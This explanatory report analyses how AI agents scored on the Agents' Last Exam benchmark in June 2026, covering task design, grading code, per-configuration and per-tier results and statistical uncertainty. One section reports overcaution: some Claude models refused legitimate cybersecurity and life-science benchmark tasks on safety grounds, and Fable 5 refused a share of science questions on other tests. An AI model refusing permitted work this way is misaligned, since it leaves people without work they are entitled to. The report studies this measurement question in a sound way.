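# How frontier AI agents scored on Agents' Last Exam in June 2026, by model, difficulty tier and occupation

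## What is Agents' Last Exam, and how is a task scored?

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) is a benchmark, led by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, that gives AI agents professional computer work and checks the files they produce. Each task comes from a project that a human expert had already completed. In the June 2026 results, the best agent fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks, and most agents completed none on the hardest of three difficulty tiers. Scores are now much higher. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9% on a later version of the exam.

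Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who introduced the benchmark, write that AI systems had beaten many well-known tests while the industries where most people work had changed much less. They attribute this largely to what the tests measured. Many asked questions with short answers, and those that had agents operate a computer mostly focused on programming and office software. The team sorted 16 earlier benchmarks into 55 occupational subfields and found that 13 subfields had no coverage. ALE covers all 55, as expected, since the list is its own. Two earlier benchmarks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, use project-length tasks, but people have to grade the results, which is expensive. ALE is intended to offer tasks of that length across many more fields and have software grade them.

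The name borrows from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. In a 30 June talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Yiyou Sun, one of the lead authors, says that "first exam" would have better described this early attempt to test real workflows.

### Agents, harnesses and configurations

An agent here is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a computer until it decides it has finished. The model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, is a trained network that takes in text and usually images and produces text. It cannot open a file or press a key on its own. The software, called the harness, supplies the tools, manages the model's memory of the job and runs the process. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor are harnesses.

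A harness works in a loop. It sends the model the instructions, the task and a record of the work so far. The model replies with either a request to use a tool, such as running a command, reading a file or clicking on the screen, or its final delivery. For a tool request, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and repeats the loop. Long jobs generate more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness also removes stale results and summarizes older parts of the record. The run ends when the model delivers its work or time runs out, and nobody reviews the work before then to point out problems such as a missing file.

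The best-known harnesses began as command-line tools, but much professional software requires a mouse. For the main results, Sun and colleagues therefore gave every harness the same 14 desktop actions, including clicking, dragging, typing, scrolling and taking a screenshot. A second model with vision handled the screen for the few models that cannot process images.

Each row of the June results table is a configuration, which is one model paired with one harness. The same model can therefore appear several times with different scores. GPT-5.5, for instance, has one row under Codex, one under Cursor and three under other harnesses. "GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%" is shorthand for the score of GPT-5.5 running in Codex.

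### Where the tasks come from

The team chose which occupations to cover using the US government's 2018 Standard Occupational Classification and O\*NET, a federal database of each job's tasks and tools. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened 1,016 O\*NET entries for computer-based work that requires expertise and produces a checkable result. After merging variants of the same job, the team had 117 occupation codes, which it grouped by type of work into 51 subfields. It then added four subfields for newer digital work that the 2018 classification lacks. The 55 subfields are grouped into 13 clusters, including engineering, life sciences, business and law. The exam excludes mainly physical jobs, such as driving.

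More than 250 experts then contributed work from their own practice, typically projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each proposal had to use the software that people in the field would choose. It also had to be a complete piece of work. Applying a colour filter to a video is too small, while moving a running cheetah into footage of a different race is about right because it requires tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching. Finally, the result had to be checkable, which rules out designing a new role-playing game with monsters. The team accepts rebuilding an existing game in a named game engine, since the result can be checked against the original. Creative tasks in the exam therefore tend to involve reproducing something that already exists, which gives agents little chance to show whether they can invent anything good.

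Between the expert's project and the finished task lie five stages:

1. An advisory committee of practitioners helps to find experts in each field.
2. The expert uploads a past project through a web form and specifies a description, the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a way of judging it.
3. Reviewers give a verdict in the style of an academic conference, from major revision to strong accept, and proposals that need revision go back to the expert.
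4. Engineers turn the accepted proposal into a runnable task, write the scoring code and do a trial run.
5. A committee of experts checks that the reference answer is correct, that the scoring limits are neither impossibly narrow nor too generous, and that the description contains enough information to do the job.

According to the talk that Snorkel AI published, the team calls a rejection in the third stage a "major revision" because Sun changed the wording to avoid discouraging contributors.

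The team had collected 1,490 task instances this way. An instance is one runnable case with its own inputs and reference answer, and several instances can share a workflow, meaning the same procedure and scoring code. Sun and colleagues report 960 workflows. They also report that 960 instances came from outside submissions and that the team commissioned the other 530, so the workflow count may be unreliable.

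Only about a tenth of the instances are public. The paper gives the number as 150 in one place and 152 in another, and the percentages in the results table fit 152. Another 1,017 are private, and 323 were still waiting for the final check. The team holds most of them back to avoid contamination. Once a task is on the internet, a developer can train on it, deliberately or not, and the score stops measuring ability. The team plans to swap private tasks into the public set, every six months according to the talk. All the June scores in the main table come from the public set, which may not be representative of the rest.

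### One task from start to finish

One of the workflows, *manufacturing/gcode*, is about machining. G-code is the language used to program computer-controlled cutting machines. The agent gets a blank project in PowerMill, a program for planning cuts, and has to create a tool path that produces a part of the right shape. The workflow has 18 instances, each with a different workpiece.

Before the agent starts, the task's code specifies the job and the type of computer it needs, then sets up a virtual machine, a simulated computer running in a data centre. It copies in the input files and launches the software, so that every agent begins from the same state. A typical machine has four processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and rendering and simulation tasks also get a graphics processor. The disk has four folders. The agent reads from *input*, uses the programs in *software* and may write only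 to *output*. It cannot access the fourth folder, *reference*, which holds the expert's answer. The agent receives a description of the task and some practical details, such as where the files are.

The agent then has up to five hours, after which the harness stops it and the scoring code marks whatever is in the output folder. An unfinished run can therefore still earn credit, though an empty folder scores zero. Sun and colleagues report that 3.8% of the runs behind the June table hit the limit. Those runs averaged 20.7 points out of 100, against 33.2 for the others. Part of that gap comes from task difficulty, because runs on the hardest tier hit the limit about twice as often as runs on the easiest. The limit had little effect on the overall mean, which would have been about half a point higher if the runs that timed out had averaged as much as the rest.

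When the agent stops, the scoring code for the machining task goes to work inside PowerMill. It first checks for collisions and gouges, that is, for moments when the tool would hit something or dig into the part. A single failure here sets the score to 0, however good the shape. If the path is safe, the code simulates the cut and takes 10,000 sample points on the surface to see how far the result lies from the expert's version. The score is then:

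**score = 0.70 × (share of surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of surface within 2.0 mm)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the surface lies within 0.3 mm of the reference and 95% lies within 2.0 mm. The score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.56 + 0.285 = 0.845.

Any point within 0.3 mm is also within 2.0 mm, so another way to read the formula is point by point. A sample that is accurate to 0.3 mm earns full credit. One that is off by more than that but by no more than 2.0 mm earns 30%, and anything worse earns nothing. Here are some more invented cases:

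| Collision check | Within 0.3 mm | Within 2.0 mm | Score | Full pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 100% | 100% | 0 | No |
| Passed | 80% | 95% | 0.845 | No |
| Passed | 99% | 100% | 0.993 | No |
| Passed | 100% | 100% | 1 | Yes |

The agent's path can differ from the expert's, since many paths can cut the same part. In the talk's question session, the speakers explained that the code checks only that there are no collisions and that the final shape matches. In other tasks, if a numerical answer can reasonably vary, experts set an acceptable range, and any answer within it gets full marks. If there are several distinct right answers, the scoring code can use a pool of them.

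### Pass rate and mean score

The June table summarizes these task scores in two figures. The full-pass rate, or pass rate, is the share of tasks on which the agent earned full credit. The mean score is the average task score on a scale from 0 to 100, including partial credit. The task above that scored 0.845 counts as 84.5 in the mean but does not count as a pass.

An agent that scores 1, 0.845 and 0 on three tasks has a pass rate of 33.3% and a mean score of 61.5. An agent that scores 0.9 on all three has a higher mean, 90, but a pass rate of 0%. The mean can never be lower than the pass rate, since every full pass counts as 100 in the average and every other result counts as zero or more. But the two measures can rank agents differently, as they did in June. Codex with GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 24.0%. The same model had the highest mean score, 45.8, when it ran in ALE-Claw,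 a simplified harness that the ALE team built as a reference. There it fully passed 35 of 152 tasks, or 23.0%.

The pass rate is closer to what an employer would want to know, which is how often the work meets the whole specification. But it treats the part that scored 0.993 the same as an empty folder. The mean score keeps that difference. However, each task's author chose the rule for awarding points, so a mean of 45.8 does not imply that the agent did 45.8% of the work, or that an expert could finish the rest in a little over half the usual time.

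Two worked examples in the paper, both from Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, show how much the rule matters. In one, the agent had to transcribe an orchestral recording and deliver a printed score, a MIDI file (a digital record of the notes) and a screenshot of the notation software. The agent exported the MIDI file, but the other two items were not confirmed. The scoring code gives zero unless all three exist, so it never compared the notes, although pitch and rhythm carry 60% of the marks. In the other task, the agent had to settle disagreements between two readers of nine chest X-rays and record its decisions in three tables. It delivered all three tables, but its decisions only partly matched the hidden answers, and it received 0.333.

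Most commonly, ALE tasks require the output to pass a safety check before it earns any credit, as in the machining task. Sun and colleagues use such checks to stop agents from collecting points for output that only looks close. Some tasks also give credit for intermediate steps. For example, if the first step is to download a certain file, the agent can get credit for having it even if every later step fails.

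### Who or what does the grading

Ordinary code grades most of ALE. Depending on the deliverable, it compares a short answer with a stored one, the cells of a spreadsheet with expected values and a tolerance for each, one 3D surface with another, or the state of a simulation with the state it should have reached. If the deliverable is a program, the grader can run it on test cases that the agent has not seen. Of the workflows whose code the team has released, 93.2% rely on code alone and 6.8% use a language model as a judge. The team got these figures by searching the scoring code for calls to a judge model. They are shares of workflows, so the shares of public tasks could differ somewhat.

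Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a 9 June overview from a company that supports the project, describes the deliverables as graded by code, with no human judges. There are no human judges, but the overview slightly overstates the role of code in the grading.

The team avoided using language models as judges where it could, for practical reasons. Judge models change between releases, which could change the agents' ranking even if the agents stayed the same. Asking a model whether a result looks right is also a poor way to separate correct work from nearly correct work, and a pass rate depends on that distinction. With code, anyone can rerun the scoring on saved files without paying model fees. Proposed tasks whose only test was a model's judgment were sent back for redesign or dropped.

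The 6.8% consists mainly of visual and creative work, such as rendered scenes, textures and animations. For these tasks, the judge model answers a list of narrow yes/no questions, and code adds up the answers. Some questions leave almost no room for opinion, such as whether the window in the game-rebuilding task has an orange, sun-like circle in its top-left corner, the mark of the engine that the agent was supposed to use. Others are looser, such as whether the placement and orientation in a texture task are "correct enough to pass", which two careful people could disagree about. The paper presents the game task early on as a good example of automatic checking, but the task's grader relies on a vision model looking at screenshots.

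The circle in the corner is also an exception to the exam's general principle that only the result counts, not the method. In the talk that Snorkel AI published, the speakers said that agents passed some biology tasks by ignoring the 3D brain viewer and working on the underlying files from the command line. The exam allows this. But the game task requires evidence of a particular engine, the music task requires a picture of notation software, and a sound-design task requires a screenshot showing real work in an audio program. An agent that reached a good result another way could still score zero on tasks like these.

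## Which agents were tested, and how did they score overall?

Sun and colleagues ran 16 pairings of a harness with a model for the main part of the June table. Six of the seven harnesses are products built for programmers: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, xAI's Grok CLI, Cursor and Droid. The first four ran only their makers' models. Cursor and Droid ran models from other companies, and Cursor also has its own model, Composer 2.5. The seventh harness is the team's own ALE-Claw.

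A pairing's score reflects both the model and the harness, so if Codex with GPT-5.5 does better than Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, either or both could be the reason. The team therefore also ran 14 models in a single harness, OpenClaw, and ran GPT-5.5 in five harnesses and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. These comparisons share some rows with the main part, so Codex with GPT-5.5 appears twice with the same numbers.

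ALE-Claw is a cut-down version, rewritten in Python, of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that works with models from many companies. It leaves out OpenClaw's scheduled prompts, messaging channels and plug-ins, which an agent doesn't need for a single exam task. The team wanted to see whether a basic loop with ordinary tools could keep up with commercial harnesses.

Every agent got the same 14 desktop tools, but each harness kept its own tools for files, commands and web searches, and its own standing instructions to the model. Unlike OpenClaw, ALE-Claw also had a helper agent for operating the screen. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 could read the screen only through a second model.

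The paper's table lists the harness and the model but not the thinking budget, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts. "Codex with GPT-5.5" therefore does not fully describe what the team ran. The public leaderboard does list the thinking budget, according to the speakers in a talk that Snorkel AI published.

### Overall results

The table below gives 14 of the 16 main pairings, in order of pass rate.

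| Harness | Model | Pass rate (%) | Mean score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 24.0 | 42.8 |
| ALE-Claw | GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 45.8 |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 22.0 | 40.5 |
| Cursor | GPT-5.5 | 20.7 | 39.6 |
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.4 | 41.8 |
| Droid | GPT-5.5 | 19.1 | ≈38.5 |
| ALE-Claw | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.4 | 40.5 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.8 | ≈31.7 |
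| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8 | 37.2 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.2 | ≈35.1 |
| ALE-Claw | GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | ≈28.3 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 7.2 | ≈12.2 |
| Grok CLI | Grok 4.3 | 6.6 | ≈19.1 |

The pass rates and most of the exact means come from Sun and colleagues. Codex's 42.8 comes from The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, a summary of the June leaderboard. The values marked ≈ are estimates that average the scores on the three difficulty tiers, weighted by the number of tasks in each. The same calculation gives results 0.2 to 1.3 points too low for the rows with a published overall mean, so the estimates are probably slightly low too.

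They cannot be exact because the tiers overlap. The tiers have 67, 55 and 38 tasks, which adds up to 160, but the overall pass rate counts each of the 152 distinct tasks once. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Berkeley centre that co-leads the exam, also gives a total of 152. It reports that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30.6% on those tasks in July.

The best result was 36.5 out of 152 tasks, and the lowest in the table was 10. The half task presumably comes from averaging over repeated runs. The team ran some configurations three times but could not afford to repeat them all, since one run of a leading agent on one task typically cost $3 to $10.

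Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established benchmark of about 100 command-line tasks. ALE has a subset, ALE-CLI, of 105 Linux tasks that an agent can attempt without a graphical desktop. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 23.3% of them, almost the same as on the full public set, so the Windows tasks alone don't explain the low overall scores. Claude Code with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 16.7% of the subset, and four other harnesses running the same model passed between 9.0% and 13.3%.

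### Fourteen models in the same harness

With OpenClaw as the harness throughout, the models scored as follows.

| Model | Developer | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 12.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Alibaba | 11.8 |
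| GLM 5.1 | Z.AI | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 9.2 |
| MiMo v2.5 | Xiaomi | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 8.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 5.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 4.3 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiMo v2.5 and MiniMax M2.7 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed a little over half as many tasks as GPT-5.5, but only two or three fewer of the 152 tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 finished within a few tasks of Claude Sonnet 4.6. In June, OpenAI's models had a sizeable lead in this harness, but there was no clear gap between open-weight models and the rest.

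This comparison does not include Claude Fable 5 or Composer 2.5, and the ranking is specific to OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 almost matched GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, but in OpenAI's own Codex it passed only 7.2% of tasks, less than a third of GPT-5.5's pass rate.

### How the order changes with the measure

Codex had the highest pass rate and ALE-Claw had the highest mean score, both with GPT-5.5. ALE-Claw fully passed one or two fewer tasks than Codex but earned more partial credit on the tasks it did not finish.

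Further down the ranking, pass rate and mean score diverge more. Claude Code with Fable 5 is third on pass rate, but its mean score of 40.5 is lower than the 41.8 for Cursor with the older Claude Opus 4.7. Cursor's runs with Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7 tie on pass rate but differ by 3.3 points on mean score. Gemini CLI ties with Claude Code running Opus 4.8 on pass rate, at 15.8%, but trails it by about 5 points on mean score. At the bottom, Codex with GPT-5.4 passed one more task than Grok CLI, but its mean score is about 7 points lower.

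A ranking of agents on this exam therefore needs to state which measure it uses. News coverage mostly used the pass rate, and the June table is also sorted by it.

### Did GPT-5.5 beat Claude Fable 5?

The headline in The Executive Brief correctly puts GPT-5.5 first with 24.0% and Claude Fable 5 third with 22.0%. This ranking is by configuration, and GPT-5.5 also takes second place, in ALE-Claw. If each model is counted once, by its best result, Fable 5 is second.

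The gap between 24.0% and 22.0% is three tasks. Whether three tasks mean anything depends on how much the scores would have moved with a different set of similar tasks. This is the sampling error. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual estimate of the standard error is:

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

For Codex with GPT-5.5, the standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 152) = 0.0346, or 3.46 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or 6.8 points either way, so the score is compatible with an underlying rate of about 17% to 31%. Claude Code with Fable 5 has a standard error of 3.36 points and a range of about 15% to 29%, which overlaps almost completely with the range for Codex.

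If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.46² + 3.36²) = 4.8 points. The 95% margin of error is then 9.5 points, nearly five times the size of the gap. The data are compatible with anything from Codex and GPT-5.5 being 11.5 points better to Fable 5 being 7.5 points better. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,400 tasks, more than twice as many as the ALE team has collected.

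This calculation doesn't account for the two agents having taken the same exam. Some tasks are easy for both and many are too hard for both, and those tasks don't help determine which agent is better. A paired comparison therefore uses only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. If the agents mostly pass the same tasks, this reduces the error considerably.

Here it is not enough to support the headline claim. The table assumes that Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 36 tasks and Fable 5 passed 33, both rounded down, and shows three ways those passes could overlap. The last column gives the probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, if a coin toss decided each task that only one of the two agents passed.

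| Both passed | Only GPT-5.5 passed | Only Fable 5 passed | Standard error of the gap | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 3 | 0 | 1.1 points | 25% |
| 28 | 8 | 5 | 2.4 points | 58% |
| 8 | 28 | 25 | 4.8 points | 78% |

The first row assumes the best case for GPT-5.5, in which it passed every task that Fable 5 passed, plus three more. Even then, if the two agents were equally good, all three of those tasks would go to the same agent a quarter of the time by chance. The last row roughly assumes that the two agents' successes were unrelated, and its error matches the 4.8 points from the simpler calculation.

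Comparing two agents task by task would help more when the gap between them is larger. In Claude Code, Fable 5 passed about ten more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8. That gap of 6.2 points is also within the simple calculation's margin of 8.8. But if Fable 5 alone passed 12 tasks and Opus 4.8 alone passed 2, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If the numbers were 25 and 15, it would be about 15%. The totals are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires each agent's score on every task, which Sun and colleagues chart.

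The same method works on mean scores, where partial credit lets the agents' scores differ on many more tasks. GPT-5.5 in Codex leads Fable 5 by 2.3 points on that measure. This lead would fall outside the 95% margin only if the differences between the two agents' scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation below about 14 points. That seems unlikely, because one failed safety check reduces a score to zero. More than half of the lead comes from the 38 hardest tasks, none of which either agent fully passed.

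An agent's score also varies from one run to the next. Across three runs, the mean score of Codex with GPT-5.5 had a standard deviation of 2 points on the easiest tier and 3 on the middle one. It led Fable 5 by 1.3 and 1.9 points on those tiers, so running the exam again could have reversed either lead.

Finally, GPT-5.5 had more chances at a high score. The June table lists it in five harnesses, with pass rates of 24.0%, 23.0%, 21.1%, 20.7% and 19.1%, an average of 21.6%. The headline uses the highest. Fable 5 appears only in Claude Code, where it scored 22.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's average and higher than three of its five results. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower in Claude Code than in its other two harnesses, so Fable 5 might have scored higher in another harness, but the table has no such run.

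The two models effectively tied, but configurations with scores further apart can be distinguished. If we treat the results as independent, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored distinguishably higher than any configuration below about 15%, which includes Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and everything under it in the main table. The order of the ten configurations above that score is mostly unsettled.

### Refusals during testing

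Fable 5's score also depends on how the testers handled refusals, where a model or its safety filters decline a request. The exam gives these filters many chances to intervene because it includes cybersecurity and life-science tasks that can resemble preparation for an attack. ALE's scoring code has no separate category for refusals, so they get zero, as if the agent had tried and failed.

In the talk Snorkel AI published, the speakers gave two reasons why a Claude model did worse than its coding results would suggest. Some Claude versions refused tasks on safety grounds, and the team had to retry those tasks several times. The model was also weak in life science and in visual and media work. The transcript calls this model "Claude 4.5" and compares it with GPT-5.5 and "Claude 3.7". Neither Claude name appears in the results of the paper, which tested Fable 5, several versions of Opus, and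 Sonnet 4.6. The speakers most likely meant Fable 5 and Opus 4.7.

Separate reporting supports that reading, at least on refusals. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes several independent tests that triggered Fable 5's safeguards. The model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam but still scored 53%, the highest score recorded up to then. The testing company Vals AI used an option that passes refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8. When it counted refusals as failures instead, Fable 5's overall score hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

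The subject-gap explanation is harder to confirm. Sun and colleagues compared Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 by field and found that both models were strong and weak in broadly the same fields. That does not rule out a gap in one or two fields, but it gives little support to the idea that Fable 5 had a weakness that GPT-5.5 lacked.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the ALE tasks it answered itself. Its overall pass rate was 22.0%, against 23.8% for Codex with GPT-5.5. Counting only the tasks Fable 5 answered narrows the gap from 1.8 percentage points to 1.0, but the gap was already too small to matter. If Fable 5 got no credit for the tasks it did not answer, its two rates imply that it answered about 147 of the 152 tasks and left about five. At its usual pass rate, it would have passed about one of those five. If it had passed all five, its overall rate would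 have been about 25%, ahead of Codex with GPT-5.5.

Whether to count refusals as failures depends on what the score is for. A refusal should score zero if the score rates the product as sold, because the customer does not get the work. If the score is meant to show what the model can do, a refusal is closer to a missing answer. Retrying after a refusal is a compromise. An ordinary user could also retry, but the reported result then leaves out refusals that the user would have met on the first attempt.

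The speakers also said in the talk that "Claude Max" had achieved the best absolute score they had recorded, at a cost of $4,000 for 100 tasks. The paper lists no configuration with that name or cost. Its most expensive one, Claude Code with Fable 5, cost $2,402 for the whole public set. The speakers may have been referring to a later run with a larger thinking budget, in which case an Anthropic model had moved ahead by 30 June.

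## How did scores fall with difficulty, and why is the hardest result quoted as both 0% and 2.6%?

The June scores fell steeply with difficulty. Codex with GPT-5.5, which had the highest overall pass rate, passed 38.1% of Near-Term tasks, 22.7% of Full-Spectrum tasks and none of the Last-Exam tasks. Four other configurations each passed one of the 38 Last-Exam tasks, or 2.6%. Both 0% and 2.6% are therefore correct June results, but for different agents.

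### How the team chose the tiers

Running the whole exam is expensive, so Sun and colleagues divided the public tasks into three tiers that other groups can run separately.

| Tier | Tasks | What it contains | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Work that agents of mid-2026 could partly complete, with the best pass rates near 40% | Leaderboard competition and quick repeated testing |
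| Full-Spectrum | 55 | Work from every one of the 55 subfields | Broad evaluation across occupations |
| Last-Exam | 38 | The hardest work, on which most agents pass nothing | Occasional tests at major milestones |

The team describes Near-Term and Last-Exam by how well current agents do on them, and Full-Spectrum by the occupations it covers, so the three tiers don't form a single scale. The descriptions don't include how long the work took an expert or how hard the expert found it. A task that a practitioner would call routine could be in Last-Exam because agents handle its software badly or because its scoring is strict. For example, Last-Exam includes the machining workflow, where a single collision means a score of zero.

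Near-zero scores on Last-Exam are also partly a result of how its tasks were chosen. Agents will do badly on tasks picked because agents failed them, and chance can exaggerate this. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of 100 tasks on any run, and passes about ten on its first. If the team then puts the other 90 in the hardest tier, the agent's pass rate there is 0%, although it would probably pass about nine of them on a second run. The description of the tiers includes neither a cut-off score nor the runs used to sort the tasks, so it is unclear how much this affected the June results.

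Full-Spectrum has less of this problem because the team chose its tasks for coverage. It has 55 tasks for 55 subfields, so each subfield must have exactly one. That makes it the best of the three tiers for estimating how agents do across the exam's whole range of work, but a poor guide to any one subfield. For example, the quantitative finance task is about pricing American-style options by simulation, and an agent could pass it and still be bad at most of the field's work.

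Eight of the 152 public tasks seem to belong to both the Near-Term and Full-Spectrum tiers. Codex's pass rates work out to 25.5 passes in Near-Term and 12.5 in Full-Spectrum, a total of 38, but its overall rate works out to 36.5. Codex passed nothing in Last-Exam, so the extra 1.5 passes must come from tasks counted in both of the other tiers.

### Pass rates and mean scores by tier

The table gives the pass rate and then the mean score for five of the main configurations.

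| Configuration | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% / 64.7 | 22.7% / 36.0 | 0.0% / 11.2 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% / 67.4 | 23.6% / 41.1 | 2.6% / 12.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% / 63.4 | 20.9% / 34.1 | 0.0% / 5.2 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9% / 61.2 | 20.0% / 37.6 | 2.6% / 11.4 |
| Grok CLI, Grok 4.3 | 9.0% / 30.4 | 7.3% / 17.0 | 0.0% / 2.3 |

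All five scored lower in each successive tier on both measures, and so did all 14 models the team ran in OpenClaw. Codex led overall because of the Near-Term tier, where it passed three or four more tasks than ALE-Claw did with the same model. It was slightly behind ALE-Claw in the other two tiers.

For a single agent, the fall in pass rate between the first two tiers is about as large as chance could produce. Codex's pass rate fell by 15.4 points, with a 95% margin of error of 16.1 points if the tiers are treated as separate samples. The 28.7-point fall in its mean score is much clearer, because the margin of error would be only about 18 points even if task scores varied as widely as a 0-to-100 scale allows.

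The two measures can also be combined to find out how far agents got on the tasks they did not fully pass. In Near-Term, Codex's full passes contributed 38.1 points to its mean of 64.7. The other 26.6 points came from the remaining 61.9% of tasks, so its average score on those was:

**26.6 / 0.619 = 43**

The same calculation gives 17 for Full-Spectrum and 11 for Last-Exam. For Claude Code with Fable 5, the three figures are 44, 17 and 5. Agents often completed a good part of the Near-Term tasks they failed, but they usually earned little credit on failed Full-Spectrum tasks. Some of this contrast comes from how the tasks were selected, since the team describes Near-Term as work that agents can partly complete.

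In Last-Exam, mean scores are more informative than pass rates because nearly all the pass rates are zero. The means in the main results range from 0.0, for Codex with GPT-5.4, to 12.8. But the tier has only 38 tasks, so a few results can change a mean a lot. In Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 10.0, against 5.2 for both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. That gap is equivalent to fully passing 1.8 tasks, so a handful of unusually good or bad results could explain it.

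The overall score depends on how many very hard tasks the team chose to release, as well as on the agent. Without the 38 Last-Exam tasks, Codex's overall pass rate would be 32.0% (36.5 out of 114) instead of 24.0%. Sun and colleagues also found that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had a higher pass rate on the full pool of tasks, including the private ones, than on the public set. They explain that the public set includes the whole Last-Exam tier, while the private pool has a larger share of Near-Term tasks.

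### Did agents run out of time on the hardest tasks?

The five-hour limit explains little of the low scores on the hardest tier.

| | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that hit the limit | 3.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Mean score of those runs | 39.2 | 17.7 | 1.3 |
| Mean score of other runs | 48.6 | 25.9 | 7.0 |

On Last-Exam, the 93.6% of runs that ended before the limit averaged only 7.0 points, and all runs together averaged about 6.6. Even if every run that hit the limit had fully passed with more time, the overall average would have been about 13, still well below the average for Full-Spectrum.

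These figures do not show what would happen if agents kept working instead of stopping before the time limit. An agent that stops after 40 minutes because it wrongly treats the task as finished counts as ending before the limit, and a longer limit would not help it.

### What the Last-Exam tasks involve

The tier covers many fields. Going by their names, its tasks include:

- extracting figures from 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission
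- investigating recorded traffic from a company's network
- auditing merger documents for consistency
- translating a manuscript in Yi, a language of south-west China
- planning a spacecraft's path with a low-thrust engine
- training a controller that makes a humanoid robot move at a set speed
- predicting the survival of lung-cancer patients from features of their scans.

Sun and colleagues rank the tasks by average score across all the agents. A robotics task that involves reconstructing a tabletop scene in Blender, a 3D graphics program, comes first. A game-theory task is second, and the financial-report task is fourth. The machining task is much further down.

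Difficult desktop software only partly explains the low scores in the hardest tier. Twenty of its 38 tasks (53%) are in ALE-CLI, the command-line subset, compared with 70% of Near-Term tasks and 76% of Full-Spectrum tasks, so the hardest tier has a larger share of Windows tasks. But none of the six configurations tested on those 20 command-line tasks passed any of them. Codex with GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 13.1 on them, not much higher than its 11.2 for the whole tier.

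An agent can earn substantial credit on a task without coming close to a pass. In one Last-Exam workflow, for example, the agent uses Moldex3D, a program that simulates how molten plastic fills a mould. It has to apply a set of process settings to a four-cavity mould, simulate the filling, packing, cooling and warping, and report the resulting pressures, forces, times, volumes and weights. The scoring code compares each number with a hidden reference and allows an error of 1%. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 0.476 because it set up the simulation properly but estimated some of the results instead of taking them from the finished simulation.

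If that run is the one in the results table, its half-finished task provided about an eighth of the configuration's total credit on the tier, where the mean score was only 10.0.

### Where 0%, 2.6% and "below 1%" come from

Four different statistics have circulated as the result on the hardest tier.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0% | The pass rate of 12 of the 16 main configurations, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Fable 5 |
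| 2.6% | The pass rate of the other four, which each passed one task out of 38 |
| Below 1% | The average pass rate of all 16, about 0.7% |
| 2.6% on average | The average pass rate in an earlier version of the paper |

GPT-5.5 passed one task in each of ALE-Claw, Cursor and Droid, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed one in Cursor. These four passes out of 608 results (16 configurations with 38 tasks each) give an average pass rate of 0.66%. This matches the paper's abstract, which gives the average as below 1%. Snorkel AI used the same figure when it introduced the team's talk on 30 June.

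Snorkel AI describes the figure as an average "across frontier models", but it averages configurations, so a model tested in several harnesses counts several times. GPT-5.5 appears in four of the 16 configurations and accounts for three of the four passes. The average also leaves out the 14 models tested in OpenClaw. None of them passed a Last-Exam task, and including them would reduce the average to about 0.35%.

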